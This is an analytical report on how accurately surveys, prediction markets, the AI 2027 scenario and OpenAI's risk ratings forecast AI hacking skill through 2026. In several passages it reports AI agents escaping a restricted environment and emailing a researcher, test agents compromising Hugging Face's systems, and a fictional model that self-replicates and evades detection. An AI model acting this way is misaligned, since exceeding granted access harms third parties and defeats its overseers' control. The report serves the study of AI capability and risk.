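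The error in the Cybench forecast, measured in months, depends on which score is used. The best published score seems to have passed 62% only when Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, about a month before respondents expected that level. But Opus 4.5 reached 82%. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points in a year, and at that pace the best model would have reached 82% around September 2026, ten months after Opus 4.5 did.

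### Why respondents guessed too low

Epoch AI infers two likely reasons for the forecasts from explanations given by a few dozen respondents. Some based their forecasts on how hard the benchmark looked instead of extending the trend in its scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid publicizing high scores, because a high score on a hacking test would bring scrutiny.

Extending the short trend available would have helped forecasters. The best score had risen from 17.5% in August 2024 to 35% in December. Another year at that pace gives 87.5%, which is too high but much closer to the actual result than 62%. A careful forecaster had some reason to discount the early rise, though, because better test set-ups had produced part of it.

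The worry about secrecy was also reasonable. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues noted that nobody had published a Cybench score for o3, although OpenAI had reported that o3 scored 58% on its internal set of professional CTF challenges, up from 23% for o1. But respondents were forecasting the best score from any developer, so secrecy would have lowered the answer only if every company with a leading model had withheld its scores, and Anthropic kept publishing them.

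The organizers may have added to the error by telling respondents that the best score was 35%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already recorded 45% for o1. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have forecast 72%, halving their error. But o1 scored 45% with ten attempts per task, and with one attempt it scored 35%, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

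Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On Cybench, 130 people gave a usable range, and 70% of those ranges included the true score of 82%, which was higher than most people's best guess. The 70% share was the lowest for any of the five benchmarks, though for AI companies' revenue only 58% of ranges included the true figure.

### Who the respondents were

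The organizers recruited through X, their mailing list and their own networks, so most respondents already followed AI closely. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%.

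The group's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, as one would expect from a group like this, which makes its low forecast for Cybench more surprising. The organizers asked about experience in AI but not in security, so it is unclear from the results whether professional hackers would have been more accurate.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of the project's own staff, Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen, came 10th and 16th of 413 forecasters, and that staff did particularly well on Cybench. But Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified and Larsen on RE-Bench, and both had predicted too much progress on those benchmarks. The staff's success on Cybench seems to reflect a general expectation of fast progress, which was more accurate where progress was fastest, more than special insight into security. Across the whole survey, people who expected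 human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected them later.

### OpenAI's risk rating

The organizers also asked about OpenAI's rating of its own models' cyber risk, which then had four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical). The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating would rise from Low to Medium by the end of 2025. The rating reached Medium before mid-April with Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports.

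One "yes" outcome is very weak evidence that a 60% forecast was good, since someone who answers 50% to everything does nearly as well. The question also set too low a bar to forecast when the skills that mattered later would arrive. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in early February 2026, about five weeks after the forecast period ended, and respondents had no cyber question about that level.

The question nearly became unanswerable when OpenAI replaced its rating scheme in April 2025. Binksmith and colleagues initially expected the change to make the matching question on chemical, biological and nuclear threats impossible to settle. If a forecast depends on a company's own risk rating and the company changes its rules, there may be no way to tell whether the forecast was right.

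None of the 2025 questions covered finding unknown flaws in real software or writing exploits, so even an exact forecast of the Cybench score would not have predicted Mythos Preview's results on Firefox.

### The same question on Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting website where people can revise their estimates until a question closes. In February 2025, eight forecasters in its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* expected a best Cybench score of 70.3%. The last estimate on the Metaculus question *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* was 82.6%, from nine forecasters.

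The later estimate was almost exactly right, but it deserves much less credit than the earlier one. A best score can't fall, so the highest score so far is always a minimum for the final answer. In February, forecasters had to predict more than ten months of progress by new models. By October, Sonnet 4.5 had raised the minimum to at least 55%. After Opus 4.5 scored 82% in November, only a better model released before New Year could change the answer. An estimate 0.6 points above that score probably reflected little more than the published result. Forecasters can be compared fairly only if they forecast on about the same date.

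The February estimates are more informative. This small crowd predicted higher scores than the survey's respondents did on all five benchmarks. Its predictions were more accurate than theirs on Cybench and on OSWorld, where it predicted 70.8%, but less accurate on the other three. On FrontierMath it predicted 65.7%, which was 25 points too high.

Even these optimists' forecast for Cybench was 12 points too low, by far their largest underestimate on a benchmark. A group of eight is too small to prove much, and some of its members may also have taken the survey. Still, both groups underestimated AI performance in security more than in any other field.

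### Expert forecasts of METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures security skill along with other skills. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, as well as members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which panelists forecast the longest 80% horizon that METR would report for any model by the end of the year. The longest when the round opened was 1.5 hours.

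The median forecast for the end of December was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among members of the public. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's forecast and within 20 minutes of the experts'.

Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 13 days before the round opened, so the panel was partly forecasting when METR would publish results. METR says its evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks and that it skips some models. A panelist who treated 1.5 hours as the current level of AI capability was therefore using an outdated figure.

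The experts also expected slow growth from that number. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. METR's results since late 2024 had shown a doubling time of 4.2 months. Continuing that trend would have given about six hours by the end of the year, nearly twice the experts' forecast, though they may have had reasons to expect a slowdown.

Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, were more confident than the public panel, whose median of three hours amounts to even odds that a model would reach that time horizon at an 80% success rate during 2026. In April, the Manifold question *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* put the chance at 86%. One trader expected the question to be cancelled because METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the newest models.

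By November the panel's forecasts for the year looked clearly too low. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes an update in which Kinniment and colleagues found that models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

If that week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, it has to be converted to an 80% horizon to compare it with the forecasts. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, eight times the best 80% horizon in April. At the same ratio, a 40-hour week corresponds to an 80% horizon of about five hours, well above every group's median forecast. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, five hours would grow to eight in about two and a half months. The median expert gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030,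 the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The difference between a forecast of 3.4 hours and a measurement of 3.1 is therefore mostly noise, but such errors are too small to explain the difference between doubling every seven months and doubling every four.

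Forecasters with good records also guessed too low. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, forecast in January 2026 that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be no more than about 40 hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her estimate in case progress had sped up. On 5 March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that these forecasts already felt "much too conservative". A horizon of one working week in November would be near the top of her range.

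### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey that closed on 25 January 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, it covered benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and uplift (how much AI improves people's work). The survey's announcement mentions Cybench only when looking back at 2025. Cybench scores were already so high that another year of forecasts would have been of limited use.

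One question in the new survey, on the doubling time of METR's horizon, bears on cyber skill. Manifold has a market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* Traders there gave a 53% chance to a doubling time under four months and 18% to one under three. The 3.6 months in Faisal's account is close to the middle of their distribution, but the answer depends on METR's data up to 31 December. So far, the traders have done better than the expert panel, at least on the pace of progress.

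### From skill to harm

To forecast harm, forecasters have to predict how well AI agents will find and exploit vulnerabilities. They also have to predict whether criminals or governments will use that skill against someone, whether the defences will fail, and whether anyone will notice the damage and report its cause.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked the expert panel, in May and June 2026, how much victims would report losing to cybercrime in the United States. The FBI had recorded nearly $21 billion for 2025, about twice the $10.3 billion for 2022. Panelists gave separate forecasts for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant through 2030 and a world in which it matches or surpasses the best people. The last column below continues the growth rate of 2022 to 2025, about 27% a year.

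| Year | Median expert, slow AI progress | Median expert, rapid AI progress | 2022–2025 growth continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $26 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $42 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $86 billion |

Even with rapid AI progress, the median expert expected losses to grow more slowly than they had recently. The forecast for that scenario rises by only about 12% a year between 2028 and 2031, when AI overtakes the best humans. Experts may expect AI to help defenders by then, or they may expect the recent growth to fade for reasons unrelated to AI. They gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more by 2031 if progress is rapid.

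These figures are weak evidence of whether AI can find and exploit software flaws, because a model that can't do so could still help fraudsters a great deal. Internet-enabled fraud made up 85% of the losses in 2025, according to daily.dev's summary of the FBI's report. If every other kind of loss doubled, the total would rise by only 15%. The panelists also expected deception, such as deepfakes and personalized messages, to be a main cause of future losses.

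GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* separates computer hacking from online fraud for this reason. It surveys 27 damage estimates and warns that many headline figures from security vendors may be too high because the vendors profit from alarm. The FBI's series avoids that problem, but it depends on victims reporting crimes. The FBI attributes $893 million of the 2025 losses, about 4%, to AI and thinks the true share is higher.

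The series can also jump for other reasons. Reported losses were just over $6.9 billion in 2021, according to the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, and rose by nearly half in 2022, before AI models could do much hacking. The panel's $31 billion for 2026 would require a similar percentage rise. The FBI usually publishes its figures the following spring, so the first check on these forecasts should come in 2027. At most one of the two sets can be tested, because the two scenarios can't both happen.

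The panel also estimated the chance of a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts put the chance that it comes by 2031 at one in four, implying roughly 15% overall. The causes they named most often included cyberattacks and mistakes that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

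### A question about infrastructure

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked whether such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in any of 19 large countries before 1 July 2026. The question opened on 19 December 2025, and 67 people made 327 forecasts. The final crowd forecast was 4%, and the question resolved "No".

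The bar for AI involvement was low, since AI-written phishing messages could count if news reports called the attack AI-enabled. The bar for damage was not very high either, since a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could be enough. But the attack had to disrupt operations, and a government, a major security company or a similar body had to link it to a state. These conditions excluded attacks by criminals without ties to a state and spying that left services running.

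Because of that last exclusion, a 2026 campaign identical to one cited in the question's background section would still have produced a "No" unless it disrupted something. In that campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out roughly 80% to 90% of a cyber espionage operation.

The 4% estimate has the same weakness as the late estimate on Metaculus, because the initiative calculated it just before the question closed, when almost no time remained for an attack. More importantly, the question was open when Mythos Preview produced its Firefox exploits and completed "The Last Ones". The crowd was right that no qualifying attack would happen, but over the same six months AI's ability to carry one out grew faster than nearly every forecast of AI skill had implied.

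## What scenario writers and AI developers predicted

The AI Futures Project, which helped run the 2025 survey, published its own forecast of AI hacking skill, which was more accurate than the survey. In April 2025 the group released *AI 2027*, a fictional account of how AI might develop through 2027. Its security supplement forecast that the best Cybench score would be 80% at the end of 2025. The survey's median forecast was 62%, and the best published score was 82%. OpenAI also predicted correctly that its models would soon reach a higher level of cyber risk, but its predictions were vague and came only a few months ahead.

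### A good hacker by late 2025

In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025. Agent-1 is meant mainly to speed up AI research, but the training tasks that teach it to write code and browse the web by itself also make it "a good hacker". Anthropic gave almost the same explanation for Mythos Preview's hacking ability a year later.

If Anthropic is right, the scenario correctly predicted where the skill would come from. This was a fairly safe prediction, though. Anthropic later described the security skills of its models up to mid-2025 as by-products too, so the process was probably under way when the scenario came out. The timing is harder to judge, because the scenario doesn't specify what a good hacker can do. At the end of 2025, general models could solve most CTF puzzles and exploit at least one small program, but nobody had shown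 that they could reliably exploit a browser engine.

In the chapter for January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that if a newer model, Agent-2, escaped from the company, it could hack into AI servers, install copies of itself and evade detection.

The writers did not present these dates as their median forecast. They considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians were somewhat later. They wrote the story up to the end of 2026 largely by extending existing trends, and thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower than they described.

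*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, predicted that AI would scare people with hacking before it scared them with bioterrorism, because AI was improving especially fast at coding, hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. OpenAI's risk ratings went in the opposite order, as the company treated its models as High risk for biology months before it did so for cyber. But Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill, which fits the prediction better.

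### From puzzle scores to a hacking horizon

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives the numbers behind the story. Dean first forecast the Cybench score of OpenBrain's best internal model, whether or not it had been released. The model could submit up to ten answers per task, with feedback on whether each was correct, but could not cost more than paying people to do the same work. Dean made the forecast by extending past scores along a logistic (S-shaped) curve.

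Dean then converted the score into a "hacking horizon", the length of hacking task, measured by how long a top five-person team would take, at which an AI can solve half of the tasks. The conversion used Cybench's first solve times. He assumed that solving every puzzle up to a given length was roughly equivalent to solving half of all hacking tasks of that length, because puzzles are better specified than real work. He then divided the result by five, so a perfect score on puzzles of up to 25 hours became a horizon of five hours.

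Dean divided by five because contest organizers guarantee that a puzzle has a solution, whereas a team attacking real software might have to try about five equally slow approaches before one worked. The number five is a guess, and the reasoning may not justify dividing at all. A real task that requires five attempts of five hours each would take a human team 25 hours, so an agent that can do it arguably has a 25-hour horizon. The published figures also don't follow strictly from the method. Each of the easiest 33 of Cybench's 40 tasks took the first human team to solve it no more than 2 hours 39 minutes, so a score of 80% should give a horizon of about 32 minutes after the division by five, but Dean gives 50 minutes.

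For dates after models reach 100% on Cybench, Dean assumed that hacking skill would grow along with the speed of AI research, which he measured as a multiple of its speed without AI help. The doubling times in the last column follow from his horizons.

| Date | Cybench | Hacking horizon | Speed of AI research | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes | 1.05 times | |
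| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes | 1.3 times | 5.2 months |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | 2 times | 4.6 months |
| April 2027 | | 24 hours | 5 times | 1.8 months |
| August 2027 | | 400 hours | 25 times | 1 month |
| December 2027 | | 200,000 hours | 1,000 times | About 2 weeks |

The implied doubling time for 2025 and 2026 is much closer to AISI's revised estimate of 4.7 months than to its first estimate of 8 months.

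### How the numbers held up

Dean's Cybench forecast for 2025 was only two points below the best published score, Opus 4.5's 82%. But the forecast was for the best internal model with ten submissions per task, which would probably have scored around 90% or more. Opus 4.5's score rose to 89% when Anthropic corrected its grading, and Opus 4.6, which scored at least 93% in early February, was probably well into development by the end of December. Dean's forecast was therefore somewhat too low, though still much better than the survey's.

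Dean's forecast for 2026 was too slow by seven to nine months. A logistic curve multiplies the odds of success by the same factor each year. Going from 40% to 80% raises the odds from two-thirds to four, a sixfold increase. Another sixfold increase gives odds of 24, or a score of 96%, which Dean seems to have rounded up to 100%. The same curve passes 95% in mid-November 2026, but Opus 4.6 passed 95% in February on Anthropic's corrected scores, and Mythos Preview did so in April.

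The horizon of 50 minutes for five people amounts to a little over four person-hours. Lyptus measured about three hours for the best models of February 2026. The two figures are close, but they measure different things:

- Five people rarely finish a job five times as fast as one, so a lone expert might need less than four hours for the same task. A team with varied skills could also solve things that a lone expert can't.
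- Dean's horizon covers hacking tasks in general and requires the AI to be no slower or more expensive than the team. Lyptus used a fixed set of prepared tasks.
- Lyptus's figure depends heavily on the token budget.

Peters, using a different test, measured a horizon of six minutes for June 2025, when Dean's figures imply nearly two person-hours. So although the match with Lyptus is encouraging, it can't show that Dean's estimate of the horizon's length was accurate to better than a factor of two or three, which is five to eight months of progress at his rate.

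With the same rough conversion, Dean's predicted horizon reaches 12 person-hours in early August 2026 and 20 in mid-November. Mythos Preview reached 12 hours in AISI's tests in April and 20 in May, so Dean's dates were about four and six months too late. Extending AISI's faster trend from Sonnet 4.5 would have given a date 19 months too late for 12-hour tasks, though seven or eight months of that error comes from AISI's stricter success rate of 80%.

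Dean also forecast the skill of DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese company. His horizons imply that DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about 11 months at the end of 2025 and six months at the end of 2026. AISI's estimates of the open-weight lag shrank similarly between 2025 and July 2026. The comparison is loose because AISI measured open-weight models rather than Chinese ones, but the best open-weight models it tested were Chinese.

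Dean's estimate of how many human hackers an AI could replace is less reliable. He predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI could replace three top hackers for a working day, meaning that it could complete 95% of the tasks such a team could do. But he calculated this from the five-hour horizon, at which the AI succeeds only half the time. If a task consists of independent steps that must all succeed, the horizon at 95% reliability is about a fourteenth of the horizon at 50%. Twenty-five person-hours then becomes less than two, about a quarter of one hacker's day.

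It is too early to test Dean's forecast of steep growth in 2027, which depends on AI making AI research much faster. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that this speed-up was behind schedule, but in November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI help. The scenario assumed that AI would double the speed of algorithmic progress by December 2026. Better algorithms account for about half of overall progress, so this implies that overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. At Anthropic, at least, AI may have sped up progress somewhat more than the scenario assumed.

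### Gradings and hindsight

The scenario's writers graded their own work in February 2026. AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that progress on measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The group averaged the predictions by category to get this figure, because seven of the 15 concern computing power. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%.

Coding was one of the areas where progress was slower than the scenario predicted. It had forecast a SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. AI Futures judged that models seemed very strong at helping people hack, but that it was "unclear how good AIs are on their own". The grading left out the security supplement's forecast for Cybench, a benchmark on which progress had been at least as fast as predicted.

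The forecasters overestimated coding scores and slightly underestimated scores on Cybench, a security benchmark. This doesn't count against the idea that one skill comes from the other, because both results are relative to the forecasts and are weak evidence of how closely the two skills are linked.

The view that progress was slow did not last long. In April, two of the writers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, brought forward their forecasts for highly capable AI coders by about 18 months, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). Their reasons included METR's time horizon, which was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, and the performance of coding agents in real use.

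FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed a more cautious forecast to the original project. In April 2026, it called many of the scenario's predictions "scarily close" to reality. It matched Mythos Preview to the scenario's late 2025 line about a good hacker, which would make the scenario a few months too early, or about right if an earlier model already qualified.

If Mythos Preview corresponds to Agent-2 instead, the skill arrived about nine months earlier than in the scenario. This comparison has some support, because when researchers told Mythos Preview to try to escape from a restricted environment, it got out, reached the internet and emailed one of them. But FutureSearch wrote that the model "hasn't reached that level", since Agent-2 can also install copies of itself on other servers and stay hidden.

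Later events were closer to what the Agent-2 chapter describes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an incident in which agents taking the ExploitGym test compromised the systems of a third party, the AI company Hugging Face. This happened by early August 2026, about five months before the chapter's date, and sooner than Dean would have expected from his poll of ten security specialists. He had asked them how long a hacking horizon an AI would need before it could take control of its own server in a well-protected data centre, and their answers pointed to a horizon of about a year. The incident involved a different kind of target, so it doesn't refute their answers, but it shows that agents could do damage outside a test with much less skill.

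FutureSearch admits that a story is hard to score, because nobody can count how many details were right or measure how close they were. For example, the scenario describes the US Department of Defense contracting with OpenBrain on a larger scale, and FutureSearch compares this with a $200 million contract that Anthropic signed in July 2025. FutureSearch places the passage in the scenario's chapter for early 2026, but it is in the chapter for late 2026, so the real contract came more than a year before the event in the scenario. The prediction could be scored as a success for its resemblance to the real contract or as a large error for its timing.

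Dean's figures leave less room for this kind of choice because he specified the numbers and dates in advance. They are also better evidence that the AI Futures Project understood the pace of progress in security, while the line about a good hacker is mainly evidence that it had the right explanation.

### OpenAI's warnings

AI developers know what they are training and can test models months before public release, so one might expect their warnings to be more accurate than outsiders' forecasts. OpenAI's warnings are the easiest to check because the company ties them to defined levels of risk.

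OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a model as having "High" cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. A model can do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases such a model. A model at the higher "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development.

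OpenAI made its clearest prediction on 18 November 2025, when its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) rated that model below High but said the company expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". OpenAI first rated a model High 11 weeks later, on 5 February 2026.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published on 10 December, said the company was planning as though each new model could reach High cybersecurity capability. It cited capture-the-flag (CTF) scores that had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex and rated it below High. OpenAI described the model's CTF results as the third jump in a row and expected the trend to continue.

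The December announcement was a plan for a possible outcome, so it could hardly have been wrong. Its description of High also differed slightly from the formal definition. A model would qualify by either developing working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems" or giving meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The second condition is easier to meet than the formal definition because a model can give meaningful help without automating an attack.

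Outsiders also could not easily have extrapolated from the CTF scores behind these warnings. Scores on professional challenges fell from 58% for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 27% for GPT-5 in August, probably because OpenAI had rebuilt the test in July, removing trivial tasks and adding recent ones. Part of the later rise probably came from compaction, which lets a model keep working after it has filled its working memory. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model OpenAI trained to use it, and OpenAI credits compaction with some of GPT-5.2-Codex's CTF performance.

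### Whether a threshold is a forecast

OpenAI applied the High rating to GPT-5.3-Codex in February as a precaution, saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was firmer, calling it the first OpenAI model that "hits" High for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). Anyone scoring a forecast of when a model would reach High would have to choose between these statements.

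OpenAI based the rating on three tests, each with a "canary" threshold meant to give early warning. CTF challenges tested whether the model could find and exploit flaws, cyber ranges tested whether it could carry out whole attacks, and CVE-Bench tested its consistency. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the targets had no active defenders and were tidier than real networks.

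A small difference on one test may have affected the date. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, and its CVE-Bench score missed the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex scored only three points higher on that test in OpenAI's later comparison, so the threshold apparently lies between the two scores. Chance alone could produce a gap that small, so GPT-5.2-Codex might have passed this test in December with slightly better luck, although it was also clearly weaker on the ranges.

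Range scores can hide progress when the test changes. In December, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completed nine of 11 scenarios, or 82%. By February, OpenAI had added four scenarios that the older model failed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of the 15, or 80%, a slightly lower percentage even though it was considerably better than the older model.

OpenAI's November statement was a forecast because OpenAI didn't only define a threshold but also expected to cross it soon. OpenAI had advantages that outsiders lacked. It could probably already see how its next models were developing, it would decide for itself whether they qualified, and it had trained GPT-5.3-Codex directly to identify vulnerabilities. These advantages made the forecast useful to outsiders, but they also meant that making it was not very impressive.

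The rating also gave some warning, because OpenAI set the canary thresholds low. OpenAI applied it two months before Anthropic showed that Mythos Preview could automate both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the clearest public example of the second way to reach High. Two months was enough for a company to speed up its software updates, but not to replace old systems.

OpenAI was just as cautious about the Critical level. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached that level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the definition, partly because experts had seen it find and exploit unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system. The public had less than four weeks'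 notice of this capability, which OpenAI had defined 16 months earlier.

In April 2026 Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tested Mythos Preview, estimated that competitors could develop similar capabilities within six to 18 months, as FutureSearch reported. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's first result on "The Last Ones" by the end of April, and Astra scored higher than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench by the start of September. Even by the stricter comparison, ExploitBench, a competitor caught up about a month before Graham's range began in October.

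### What the sceptics got right

Few sceptics said how long AI would remain unable to find and exploit serious flaws. Most described what models could not do at the time, and they were usually right.

In April 2025 OpenAI said that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe cyber risks, even without safeguards, which was consistent with AISI's results at the time. But OpenAI also expected systems that could create such risks "soon", and it applied the High rating less than ten months later.

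The AI 2027 scenario seemed far-fetched to FutureSearch's forecasters in April 2025. They expected research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention to delay superhuman coders until about 2032. They were right that progress in 2025 would be slower than in the scenario, and its writers moved towards their view during the year. But the forecast for superhuman coders was a poor guide to when AI would be able to hack. Even after Mythos Preview had written its Firefox exploits, FutureSearch moved that forecast only from 2032 to 2031.

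Irregular gave a more technical reason for doubt in February 2026. It called OpenAI's High rating a "conservative deployment posture" and found that GPT-5.3-Codex was strong on short, well-defined tasks but weak at long-term planning, adapting to new situations and evading defences. Mythos Preview's results on Irregular's longer attack scenarios soon showed that models were getting better at planning, but they were still weak at evading defences in September.

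Anthropic's March remark that Opus 4.6 was weak at exploitation became outdated even sooner. The doubts that followed Mythos Preview held up better because they were about finding vulnerabilities. After the curl search in May, Stenberg correctly said that the model's advantage over earlier tools was unproven, but he had not tested its ability to write exploits, which had improved most.
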